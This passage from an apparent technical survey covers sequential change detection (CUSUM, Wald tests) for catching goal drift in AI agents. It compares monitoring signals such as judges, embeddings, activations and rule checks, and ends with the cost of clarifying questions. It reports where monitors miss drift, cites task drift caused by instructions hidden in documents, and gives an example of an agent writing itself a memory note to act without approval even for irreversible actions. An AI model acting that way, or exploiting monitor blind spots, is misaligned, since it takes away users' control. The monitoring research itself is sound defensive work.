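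Delay is harder to summarise, because it depends on when drift begins and on the earlier observations. If a few chance flags have already raised *W* to 5 when the drift starts, one more flag is enough to trigger the alarm. Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) uses the average delay for the worst-case change point and the worst-case sequence of earlier observations. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) takes the worst case over the change point alone and averages over the earlier observations, counting only cases with no false alarm before the change.

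Pollak's measure is never larger than Lorden's, and Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider it better suited to practice because Lorden's is too pessimistic. The figures for CUSUM are the same under both measures, because its worst case under each is drift that begins when *W* is zero.

### The lower bound on delay

For a given average run length, no rule can push the delay much below a certain limit:

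delay ≥ about ln(average run length) / *D*

Suppose a rule usually alarms within *m* steps of the onset of drift. Over a long stretch of *m* drifted steps, the evidence totals about *mD*, so the sequences that set off the alarm are only about *e*^(*mD*) times as likely under drift as in healthy work. Healthy work must therefore produce such sequences by chance about once in every *e*^(*mD*) stretches. To keep false alarms 1,000 steps apart, *e*^(*mD*) has to be around 1,000, so *m* must be at least about ln(1,000)/*D*. Itkin explains more simply that the false-alarm requirement sets how much evidence the rule must collect, and that each step supplies *D* of it on average.

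Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM attains this limit as the average run length grows without bound. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at any average run length. Ritov proved the same result by a different argument in 1990. Lai later extended the lower bound to Pollak's measure. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky noted in 2011 that nobody had yet found the exactly optimal rule by that measure, although several rules come very close.

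With the judge from the example, an average run length of 1,000 implies a delay of about 6.9/0.96, or 7 steps. Since the judge's output takes only two values, the exact performance of CUSUM can also be worked out by following every value that *W* can take:

| CUSUM threshold | Flags in a row that suffice | Average run length | Mean delay (steps) | Delay from the formula (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
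| 2.3 | 1 | 19 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 4.7 | 2 | 345 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 6.9 | 3 | 4,500 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| 9.4 | 4 | 54,000 | 10.0 | 11.4 |

At a threshold of 6.9, the average run length is 4,500, well above the guaranteed 1,000. The real delays are slightly shorter than the formula gives, because the formula is exact only in the limit. But the gap stays close to 1.4 steps in the last three rows, so the formula correctly predicts how fast the delay grows.

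Delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.4 steps. To limit needless questions to 1% of its 200-step runs, a team would need an average run length of about 20,000, and it would detect drift only about three steps later than with 1,000. In the finance example, a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 would stop the agent around step 127 on average, more than twenty steps before it starts to alter the ledger.

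The alarm rule also makes some difference. Waiting for three flags in a row gives an average run length of 7,500 with this judge, but a delay of 11 steps, compared with 6.9 for CUSUM. Reducing false alarms by this much should add only about half a step of delay, and this rule adds about four.

The quality of the signal matters most. The invented check from the first section, which flagged 10% of healthy steps and 40% of drifted ones, has an information rate of 0.31, a third of the judge's. For an average run length of 1,000, its delay would be about 22 steps, compared with 7 for the judge, and no choice of rule can make up the difference.

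### Drift that is slow, weak or brief

These results assume that the signal changes abruptly, by a known amount, and stays changed. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that change detection should become a central tool for monitoring deployed language models, but expects messier data, in which each observation depends on earlier ones and the signal may keep changing after the change point.

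A CUSUM tuned to abrupt drift can be slow to detect gradual drift. With the weights of 2.36 and −0.74, *W* tends to rise only while the judge flags more than 24% of steps. Suppose drift raises the flag rate from 5.2% by one percentage point per step. *W* still tends to fall for the first 18 steps, so evidence of the drift may not start to build up until more than twice the usual delay has passed.

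The designer can address this by tuning the rule to the weakest drift worth catching. If the designer assumes that drift raises the flag rate to only 20%, a flag adds 1.35, an unflagged step subtracts 0.17, and *W* tends to rise once the flag rate passes 11%. The threshold of 6.9 keeps its guarantee, but abrupt drift at the judge's full 54.8% now takes about 10 steps to detect instead of 7. Drift that raises the flag rate to only 20% takes about 52 steps, which may be longer than the rest of the run.

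Tuning does not help if the signal misses slow drift. Dubey tested monitors that learn from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, then add up the prediction errors with CUSUM. On four of five sets of real agent runs, his main monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes. Every monitor of this type missed slow drift, because each step remained predictable from the one before, so there was little error to add up. To catch slow drift, a signal has to compare the current step with the original goal, not just the previous step.

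Designers often don't know what drift will look like, so other rules estimate it from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio rule finds, for every possible change point, the drifted distribution that best fits the observations since then. A mixture rule averages over the possible distributions instead of choosing the best. Both usually have to reprocess the whole history at every step, so practical versions of the generalised rule search only a recent window.

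Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, offer an alternative that takes less computation. Their rule estimates the drifted distribution from the last few observations and uses that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update for the next one. The estimate excludes the observation being scored, so an observation cannot look suspicious merely because the distribution was fitted to it. They proved that the delay approaches that of a CUSUM that knows the drifted distribution as the average run length grows without limit, provided that the window also grows, but more slowly than the logarithm of the average run length. This result offers less assurance for an agent whose whole delay should be about seven steps, because the window can then hold only a few yes-or-no verdicts, too few to estimate a flag rate well.

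Drift may also happen in stages. The finance agent first traces invoices and only later writes to the ledger, and the two activities could produce different flag rates. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes CUSUM variants that handle this case by allowing for several phases of unknown length before the data settle into a final pattern. The survey treats a change that reverses itself as a separate problem, where the aim is to detect it before it ends. An agent that chases a stray invoice for five steps and then returns to its report would raise *W* to about 5 on average, and *W* would take about eight healthy steps to fall back to zero. With a threshold of 6.9, such a detour would usually not raise an alarm, which is what the user wants if it did no harm.

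If a run ends soon after drift begins, a monitor has little evidence to accumulate. In Dubey's tests on deliberately disrupted runs, a monitor that accumulated evidence detected 40 percentage points more failures than one without memory when at least nine steps followed the onset, but only 9 points more when three or fewer did. In a separate collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, and only 7% continued for nine or more steps after it.

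Weak changes can be hard to detect within a single run. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) simulated 100-turn conversations in which a model's accuracy started at 80% and then dropped. At a 5% false-alarm target, the detectors reached an 80% chance of catching the drop within 33 turns only if it was about 50 percentage points. The scheduled changes in his experiments with real models were 10 to 30 points. Smaller drops take longer to detect because each turn provides less information about the change. A fall from 80% to 60% has an information rate of only 0.10, so with an average run length of 1,000, the lower bound would imply a delay of about 66 turns.

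Şenol's simulated detectors could catch a drop of 10 points when they combined 18 conversations at each turn. This would help a developer whose agents all start to fail in the same way, but not a user whose one agent has drifted. The judge's jump from 5.2% to 54.8% is about 50 points, close to the smallest change that Şenol found to be reliably detectable in a single run.

### Steps that depend on each other

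The least realistic assumption in the judge example is that steps are independent. Suppose the judge still flags 5.2% of healthy steps overall, but after a flag it flags the next healthy step half the time, perhaps because the agent is still working on the same awkward file. Three flags in a row would occur about every 150 healthy steps, instead of every 7,500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 alarms at least that often, so its average run length would fall from 4,500 steps to about 150 or fewer.

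CUSUM can handle dependent steps if each log-likelihood ratio is calculated from the probability of the new observation given the earlier ones. If drifted steps remain independent, a flag straight after another flag now adds only ln(0.548/0.5), or 0.09, because it is nearly as common in healthy work as in drifted work. A flag after an unflagged step adds 3.0. Lai showed that, under certain conditions, this version of CUSUM is still optimal in the limit, with the long-run average evidence per step in place of *D*. In this example that average falls from 0.96 to 0.59, so the delay for an average run length of 1,000 rises from about 7 steps to 12.

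To use this version, a designer needs to know how flags follow one another in both healthy and drifted work, which requires much more information than the two flag rates. The average run length is also a less complete measure here. With dependent data, the wait for a false alarm need not follow an exponential distribution, so the risk could be high in one part of the run without changing the average. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky suggest instead limiting the chance of a false alarm within any window of a given length.

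Itkin tested how well the formulas predict delay in real language-model output, with one score for each token. From 33 measured features of the text, he estimated an information rate of 3.5, which implies a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. His best detector, a small neural network whose output was fed into CUSUM, caught only 24% of cases and took 11.5 tokens on average to catch those.

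Most of the gap came from the score. A CUSUM can add up any score that tends to fall before the change and rise after it. But Itkin proved that the resulting information rate cannot exceed *D*, and equals it only if the score is a rescaled log-likelihood ratio. His network's score achieved a rate of 0.78, which implies a delay of 5.9 tokens. Multiplying the score by a constant leaves this rate unchanged, so rescaling a judge's confidence scores would not help it detect drift any sooner.

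The remaining difference, between 5.9 and 11.5 tokens, involves dependence between neighbouring scores, which had a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for dependent data predicted a delay of 126 tokens, about ten times too long. That correction applies to delays much longer than the stretch over which scores remain correlated, and here detection took only about half that stretch. Agents could face the same problem, since a useful alarm has to come within a few steps. A designer would therefore do better to measure false alarms and delays on recorded runs than to rely on either formula.

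### A wrong goal from the first step

If the agent misunderstood its task at the start, the run has no change point. A detector that learns from the run's own early steps will miss the error, as it would miss drift inherited from an earlier run. Şenol found a similar problem when GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B had to track budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within the first twenty turns, before any detector had a period of good performance to learn from.

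A judge with known flag rates doesn't need such a period. If the judge can recognise the wrong goal, CUSUM detects an error present from the start as quickly as drift that begins later, since *W* starts at zero. But checking the goal at the start of a run is a simpler problem than the one CUSUM is designed for, because there is no change point to find. The agent has either understood the task or it hasn't, and the natural way to decide between the two is a sequential test, which Wald developed in the 1940s. The test adds up the same log-likelihood ratios without resetting the sum, and stops when the sum reaches either of two limits. The upper limit signals that the goal is wrong, and the lower one that it is right.

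For example, a designer might accept stopping 1% of healthy runs and missing 5% of wrong ones. Wald's approximations then put the limits at ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 and ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. Two flagged steps at the start would stop the run, and five unflagged ones would clear it. The test would take roughly five steps on average, whether the run is healthy or wrong. The test ends once it clears the run, so a change detector would have to take over from there.

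*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential testing to agents throughout a run. Another model scores each step, and the method calculates how much more likely the whole series of scores so far is in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. It therefore allows for dependence between steps, and it limits the chance of ever stopping a successful run, however long the run is. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

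Because this test has no reset, it suits runs that are headed for failure from the start better than runs that go wrong late. With the judge's flag rates, a plain sequential test that allowed false alarms in 1% of runs would have a score of about −69 when the finance agent began to drift, and would need about 77 more steps to raise an alarm. By then the agent would have been altering the ledger for more than 40 steps. Sadhuka and colleagues' method may do better, since it learns the likelihoods from complete runs, some of which may have failed late.

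Neither kind of rule can detect a misunderstanding that doesn't change the signal, such as the mix-up of calendar and fiscal quarters in Gulati and colleagues' example. A judge that compares the agent's steps with the written request would be no more likely to flag these steps than correct ones, so the information rate would be close to zero and the delay practically unlimited. The agent can resolve such a misunderstanding only by asking the user, ideally before the first step.

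## Signals that could reveal drift

An alarm rule can detect drift only as fast as its signal supplies evidence. A developer can use a judge's verdict, compare the agent's steps with the stated goal, look for behaviour that is rare in healthy runs, check whether the agent has broken fixed rules, read the numbers inside the model, or rely on the agent's own uncertainty. These signals differ in the resources they need and the kinds of drift they miss. Researchers report the signals' accuracy in different units, so comparing them requires a common scale.

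### The information rate of a score

A designer who knows how often a judge flags healthy and drifted steps can work out the log-likelihood ratio of each verdict. For most other signals, nobody knows the two distributions. The designer has only a score, such as a similarity or a prediction error, and can feed it into CUSUM after subtracting a suitable constant. Itkin gives the information rate of any such score:

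information rate = *ω* × (mean of *Y* after drift begins)

Here *Y* is the amount the score adds to the sum at each step. The Lundberg exponent *ω* is the positive number that makes *e*^(*ωY*) average 1 in healthy work.

In healthy work, the sum reaches a threshold *h* by chance about once every *e*^(*ωh*) steps, which is roughly the average run length. After drift begins, the sum rises on average by the mean of *Y* per step, so it reaches the threshold in about *h*/(mean of *Y*) steps. The delay is therefore about ln(average run length) divided by the information rate. For the log-likelihood ratio, *ω* is 1 and the information rate reaches its maximum, *D*.

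Badly chosen weights can lose most of the information in a good signal. Suppose the designer adds 1 for each flag from the judge and subtracts 1 for each unflagged step. With flag rates of 5.2% before drift and 54.8% after, *ω* is 2.90 and the mean after drift is 0.096, so the information rate is 0.28 instead of 0.96. For an average run length of 1,000, the detection delay rises from about 7 steps to about 25.

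If the score is roughly normally distributed, with the same spread before and after drift, the rate is half the square of the shift in the mean score, measured in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation gives a rate of 0.5 and a delay of about 14 steps. Under the same assumptions, the rate can also be calculated from the AUC, which many studies report. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 0.83 for single steps corresponds to a rate of about 0.9, and an AUC of 0.55 to a rate of only 0.016, which would mean a delay of more than 400 steps.

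In Itkin's study of made-up text, the score from a trained network took 11 to 13 tokens to detect an onset, compared with the minimum of 1.3, and it missed more than two thirds of the onsets. The average delay was 56 to 66 tokens when each missed onset was counted as a delay lasting to the end of the text.

The network's score captured less than a quarter of the available information, partly because a running sum responds to a shift in the average, while the features of faithful and made-up text differed mostly in their spread. The shift in the average accounted for 0.40 of the 3.5 units of information per token. Itkin then added a feature that measured how far five regenerated texts contradicted the original. This feature contained new information but did not shorten the detection delay.

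Improving the score still helped more than accumulating it over tokens. At the same false-alarm rate, a linear classifier that looked at one token at a time took 30.8 tokens to detect an onset, and a nonlinear one took 17.9. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier reduced the delay by another 4.5 tokens. A team building a drift detector should probably put more effort into the score than into accumulation.

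### Scores that keep falling after drift

The delay formula applies only if the score's mean becomes positive after drift. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when it doesn't. They studied agents that store the results of earlier reasoning for reuse and count each result's successes and failures to decide whether to keep trusting it. A counter of this kind that cannot go below zero is a CUSUM with arbitrary weights.

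Suppose a check flags 5% of healthy steps and 25% of drifted ones, and the counter again adds 1 for a flag and subtracts 1 otherwise. Its mean change per step is −0.9 in healthy work and −0.5 after drift, so the sum still tends to return to zero. An alarm after drift then requires a chance cluster of flags, much like a false alarm. The delay grows as a power of the average run length (0.373 with these rates) rather than as its logarithm.

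If the alarm threshold is set so that false alarms are about 150,000 steps apart on average, this counter takes about 230 steps to detect the change. If they are 3 million steps apart, it takes about 720. Adding 7 for a flag and subtracting 1 otherwise, which is close to using the log-likelihood ratio, reduces these delays to 41 and 54 steps. If the counter's average change per step after drift is zero, the delay grows with the square of the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

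The fault is easy to overlook because the flag rate has risen fivefold and the counter rarely raises a false alarm. An agent that has only partly drifted could produce such a modest rise, for instance by tracing a stray invoice every few steps while still working on the report. Counters without a floor at zero are worse. Their totals fall below zero during healthy work, and Zhou and colleagues show that some of these counters may never detect a partial change.

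### Similarity to the stated goal

The most direct signal is the distance between what the agent is doing and what the user asked for. Software can estimate this distance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A small model can calculate an embedding in a fraction of a second.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for coding agents. It compares text with 25 example sentences that describe good habits and 35 that describe known mistakes, such as assuming that a deployment worked because the service is running. The drift score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. The tool scores the user's prompts, not the agent's steps, so in the finance example, where the manager writes one prompt and then waits,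 it would produce one score at the start and none at step 120.

Wang set the alarm thresholds on 100 invented prompts, half of which showed a deviation. On these prompts, the AUC was 0.51 when the examples were abstract maxims and 0.79 after Wang rewrote them as concrete actions in the first person. Using a multilingual embedding model raised it to 0.84. Adding ten examples adapted from prompts that the tool had misclassified raised it to 0.92, but Wang acknowledges that this contaminates the test. In the abstract, Wang also reports an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang defers the result to a later release, so the tool's accuracy in real use is uncertain.

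Because rewording has a large effect, measurements of distance from a goal may be unreliable. A user states a goal as a result, such as a report on the third quarter, but an agent's steps are queries and file edits, which can look unlike the goal even when the work is going well.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applied embeddings to the agent's own steps. GPT-5 created faulty runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones, such as a search for new apps while changing a phone contract. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, and its maximum is 1. Averaging the embeddings of all steps and looking for outliers scored at most 0.69, because the average hides a few odd steps. A model that learned to match tasks with suitable steps scored about 0.82. A model that also learned the usual order of steps scored 0.88 to 0.94 and took 32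 milliseconds per run.

That model was less accurate on longer runs because it compresses every run into a list of the same length. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. A run of 200 steps is far outside this range. The inserted steps were also easier to notice than much real drift. When the finance agent drifts from reporting on revenue to tracing invoices, it still works with the same regions, amounts and databases, so the distance from the goal might barely change.

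### Surprise relative to healthy runs

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs, so it needs no examples of drift. It describes each step with 43 numbers: 32 summarise the text, four measure the model's uncertainty about its own words, and seven describe the action, including how long it took and whether it returned an error. A small network predicts each step's numbers from those of earlier steps.

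Dubey keeps a separate CUSUM of the prediction errors for each of the three groups and raises an alarm when any sum crosses the threshold. A single sum would miss a change limited to the four uncertainty numbers, because it would average the errors over all 43. Most of the monitor's advantage came from keeping separate sums rather than from the network, and another type of network did even better with the same method. Collecting and scoring the numbers takes less than a millisecond per step.

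The tests covered 2,823 runs in three agent frameworks, with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey introduced faults at known steps, and the share that the main monitor caught varied widely between collections of runs:

| Fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Abrupt goal drift | 66–86% on four of five collections |
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
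| Wrong document returned | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in the agent's actions better than changes in the content the agent handles. Its advantage over a monitor without memory is large only when many steps follow after drift begins.

It did poorly on failures that arose naturally. Dubey ran 30 tasks at a setting that makes a model's output more random, and 11 failed without a deliberately introduced fault. The behavioural monitors caught one of the three runs with invented figures, and overall rated the failed runs no more suspicious than the healthy ones. Even after recalibration on runs at the same setting, 36% of healthy runs set off an alarm.

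None of those 11 failures was goal drift. Seven runs stopped without an answer, three contained invented counts, and one blended in unsupported material. The results show that surprise can reveal an abrupt goal change that a researcher has inserted, but they don't show how well it works on drift that develops naturally. A threshold learned in one deployment also often fails in another. On another team's runs, the monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.745, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of failures.

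### Patterns in the agent's actions

Software can detect some warning signs without a model of healthy behaviour. An agent may repeat the same call, hit repeated tool errors, or drop one of the user's conditions from a search, as the agents in Voroshilov's experiment did before some of them sent improper emails. Counting these events takes almost no computation.

Monitoring only the type of action may reveal drift too late to be useful. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that received only each step's tool name and status. With a target of 10% false alarms, it caught most of the failed runs on three of four benchmarks, but its alarms came just before the run ended. In the finance example, a monitor like this would detect little at step 120, when the agent switches from one kind of database query to another. The first new type of action is the write to the ledger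 at step 150.

The main monitor in *PrefixGuard* also reads the arguments and results of each call. It learns from finished runs labeled only as successes or failures, and it doesn't call a language model while the agent is working. With the same target for false alarms, it gave earlier warnings and caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

Such figures may largely reflect how hard the tasks are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, without using any data from the run, has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUC is 0.50 because all ten attempts get the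 same score.

In one analysis of large collections of runs, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUC involved different tasks or different models. When the comparison was limited to attempts at the same task by the same model, monitors that looked at the early part of a run had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early saved resources only when this figure reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal became stronger later in the run.

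A score that mostly measures task difficulty is even less useful for detecting drift than for predicting failure. The finance task is equally difficult at steps 119 and 121, so such a score gives almost no information about a change between them.

A change in the agent's actions can also be harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026) checks how stored memories influence an agent by comparing its decisions before and after a memory is changed. It uses fixed rules to detect whether the agent chose a different tool, different arguments or a different structure for the work, which needs fewer resources than using a judge. It then separately tests whether the change affected security or the completion of the task.

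### A judge's verdict

The judge in the finance example has the average error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Dubey tested on 161 prompts. The model's performance varied widely by type of failure. It flagged all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases in which the agent had received corrupted data. The surprise-based monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same collection.

The judge could therefore be faster on goal drift alone than its average suggests. If it flags every drifted step and 5.2% of healthy ones, its information rate is 2.96, and the delay for an average run length of 1,000 is about 2 steps instead of 7. The judge flagged all 21 cases of goal drift, but a judge with a true detection rate of 87% would also do so about one time in twenty. That rate would still give a delay of only about 3 steps. A larger doubt is whether the judge would do as well on gradual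 drift.

A judge that reads every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to follow each run and raise an alarm at the decisive error, the first mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model they tested, found the right step in 54% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 43% of healthy runs. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only 5.2% of steps, each independently, would flag at least one step in 41% of ten-step runs.

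These judges raised the alarm at their first flag. Feeding their verdicts into CUSUM should prevent many of the false alarms, but it would delay detection by a few steps. Another option is to train a judge for the job. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to find decisive errors, and it located the right step in 60% of failed runs and raised false alarms in only 2.4% of healthy ones. However, it was much less accurate on open-ended agent tasks than on mathematics and coding, and a decisive error may be a simple factual mistake that involves no drift.

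The judge's accuracy probably also depends on what it is asked. When Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro predict whether a run would fail within three steps, it did no better than simple statistics on the counts of different actions. Judging whether the latest steps serve the user's request is arguably easier, because it requires no forecast. The judge does need to see the original request, since a summary that has lost the rule about the ledger would mislead it as well as the agent.

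The main drawbacks are delay and cost. Advani measured 557 to 735 milliseconds per verdict for commercial judges, and Dubey estimates that judging every step costs more than running the agent. Dubey also simulated a cheap monitor that calls the judge only when it finds something suspicious. With the judge's measured error rates, this took 6% of the calls but kept only 43% of the detections. The monitor and the judge miss different failures, but a judge that runs only when the monitor flags something cannot catch the failures the monitor misses.

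### Explicit checks

If the user or developer can state a requirement precisely, ordinary code can test it. One of Dubey's checks recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Together they caught 96% of failures in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the surprise-based monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in that set, but they did almost as well on 120 later runs, catching 93% of failures with no false alarms.

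Checks like these don't need to be calibrated or to accumulate evidence. If healthy work never triggers a check, a single flag is conclusive. In the finance example, a check for writes to the ledger would catch or block the first correction at step 150.

But a check covers only what someone specified. The ledger rule would not flag the thirty steps of invoice tracing that come first, because reading invoices breaks no rule. Dubey's third check tested whether each tool result had a form that the tool can produce. It raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of cases of corrupted data, but it caught no goal drift.

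Explicit checks can also find violations in successful runs. Huang and colleagues tested five rules for tool use in simulated retail work and found that 21 of 265 successful runs broke at least one. A monitor trained on outcomes would treat those 21 runs as good behaviour. Explicit checks are therefore a better signal than predictions of success for detecting when an agent breaks limits on how it may work.

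### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used them to detect what they called task drift, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document instead of the user's. They recorded the activations at the last token of the input, first with only the user's request and then with the document added. A linear classifier trained on the difference between the two achieved an AUC above 0.99 on six models, even for kinds of attack not in its training data.

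The method relies on a clear before and after. When an agent drifts into tracing invoices on its own, no single document marks the change. A hidden instruction may also produce a much stronger signal than a gradual change of priorities.

Later work suggests that drift without a hidden instruction can leave a trace too. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Llama-3.3-70B as it chose a value for a tool call. Biased entries in its memory moved the activations in the same directions as explicit instructions to behave that way. They also reduced the attention, or weight, that the model gave to task-relevant parts of its context. These measurements explain how such drift arises at one selected token, but they are not a working detector.

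*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used activations to predict whether a run would fail. The agents were small open models that crafted items in a text game or shopped on a simulated website. Linear classifiers on the activations were generally informative within the first two rounds, while simple measures of the agent's behaviour became useful only around the third or fourth. Adding those measures to the classifiers did not improve the predictions. In the best case, stopping runs predicted to fail cut the generated text by 60% while keeping 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.

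A warning in the first round can hardly indicate goal drift, because the agent has had no time to drift. It may instead reflect a misunderstood request or a hard task. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by picking up on the difficulty of the problem, the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that activations gave only a weak signal early in a run when they compared attempts at the same task. The signals they measured were stronger for less capable agents, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

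Reading activations adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that this rules out hosted models, so a manager who uses a commercial agent would depend on its provider to run the detector. It also notes that these methods compare the agent with its assigned task, not with its lasting role in an organisation. They could therefore miss a breach of a company rule that the request doesn't mention.

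### The agent's own doubt

An agent's uncertainty would be easy to measure, but it may add little to drift detection. The software could look at the probabilities the model gave its own words, or ask the agent whether it is still on track. When Dubey removed the uncertainty numbers from the monitor in four collections of runs, the monitor's accuracy did not change.

*AgentForesight* offers a less direct test because it applied uncertainty and self-reflection methods to an outside auditor, not to the agent itself. The uncertainty method scored 14 out of 100 on a combined measure of finding the exact step of the decisive error, and self-reflection scored 23. The same small model scored 21 as an ordinary judge and 66 after training for the task.

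A more basic limitation is that uncertainty shows that a step is difficult, but a drifted agent may find its new goal easy. If compaction has removed the rule about the ledger, an agent that checks whether a correction agrees with its instructions will find no conflict. Uncertainty may be more useful before the work starts, when the agent can notice that "quarter" has two possible meanings and ask which one the user wants.

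## What a question costs and what a late one loses

Even with a good signal, an agent will sometimes ask needlessly and sometimes ask late. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake is for the user. Researchers have partly measured the effects of both, mostly in laboratory tasks and simulations.

### Interruption, waiting and trust

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking the user a question: the user has to switch attention, work stops until they answer, and too many questions reduce their confidence in the agent.

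Two older experiments measured how interruptions affect people. In one, reported in *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted 16 people who were editing a document, summarising a video or searching for a publication. Each interruption filled the screen with a news paragraph, and people had to pick a title for it. The researchers predicted that interruptions would disturb people less between subtasks, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, than in the middle of one. Annoyance was 56% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best ones, and frustration was 49% higher. Timing had no significant effect on how long the task took or how soon people returned to it, although the software recorded events only to the nearest second.

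Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people can work faster when interrupted. They had 48 people answer emails in the role of a personnel manager while a supervisor contacted them with a question about every two minutes. The emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and about 20.5 minutes with them, excluding the time spent on the interruptions. Interrupted people made no more errors but wrote slightly shorter replies. Their stress rose from 6.9 to about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort. Whether the questions were on the same subject as the emails made no difference to the time taken. Gulati and colleagues cite this study for the burden of recovering from an interruption, but it found more strain and no lost time.

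More demanding work may take longer to resume. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for software developers interrupted during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes for those interrupted during architecture or security work.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day JetBrains field study of 15 professional developers, found that they accepted an assistant's suggestions more readily just after committing a finished change than in the middle of a task. Timing a question is harder for an agent on a long run, because it can detect natural breaks in its own work but usually not what the user is doing. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so many users are probably still watching when it ends. After 45 minutes, the user has probably moved on to other work. A question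 may then interrupt that work, or wait unread and delay the agent.

Users' behaviour suggests that they find frequent approvals burdensome. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without requiring approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Growing trust could also explain this increase. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

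The effect of questions on trust is less clear than Pu and colleagues suggest. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before it answered. These people were more satisfied, and their general trust in the assistant did not change. But they spent less time reviewing the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, even when an answer broke a requirement in the task description. They were especially likely to accept such an error when a question had covered that part of the decision.

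In the finance example, the manager might therefore check the ledger less carefully after answering a question about it. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked from that of receiving a more personal answer. They also used only two well-chosen questions, which is little evidence of how people would react to a tenth, unnecessary one.

A needless question can also prevent a useful one later. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent with long-term memory asked a user to confirm deleting a file they had added that morning. The user told it not to ask and to just do it. The agent then saved a note to act without approval "even for irreversible actions", though the user had never said that.

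### A formula for the user's attention

Counting questions treats a useful one and a needless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge more for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking:

attention cost = Σ (1 + *e* + *w*), where *e* = 1 − *r*/20 and *w* = 1 − *v*/10

The sum covers every question the agent chooses to ask, but not compulsory steps such as identity checks. A language model rates how easy each question is to read (*r*, from 0 to 20) and how much it is worth asking (*v*, from 0 to 10). A question gets a high *v* only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. Each question therefore adds a penalty of between 1 and 3 units.

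Suppose the finance agent asks whether "quarter" means a fiscal or a calendar quarter. If the question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, it costs 1.2 units. An equally readable question about whether the manager still wants figures by region might score 1 for value, because she has already said she does, and would cost 2.0 units. Most false alarms will lead to questions of this second kind, because the original instruction already contains the answer. The instruction may also contain the answer after real drift, so the agent should reread it before asking.

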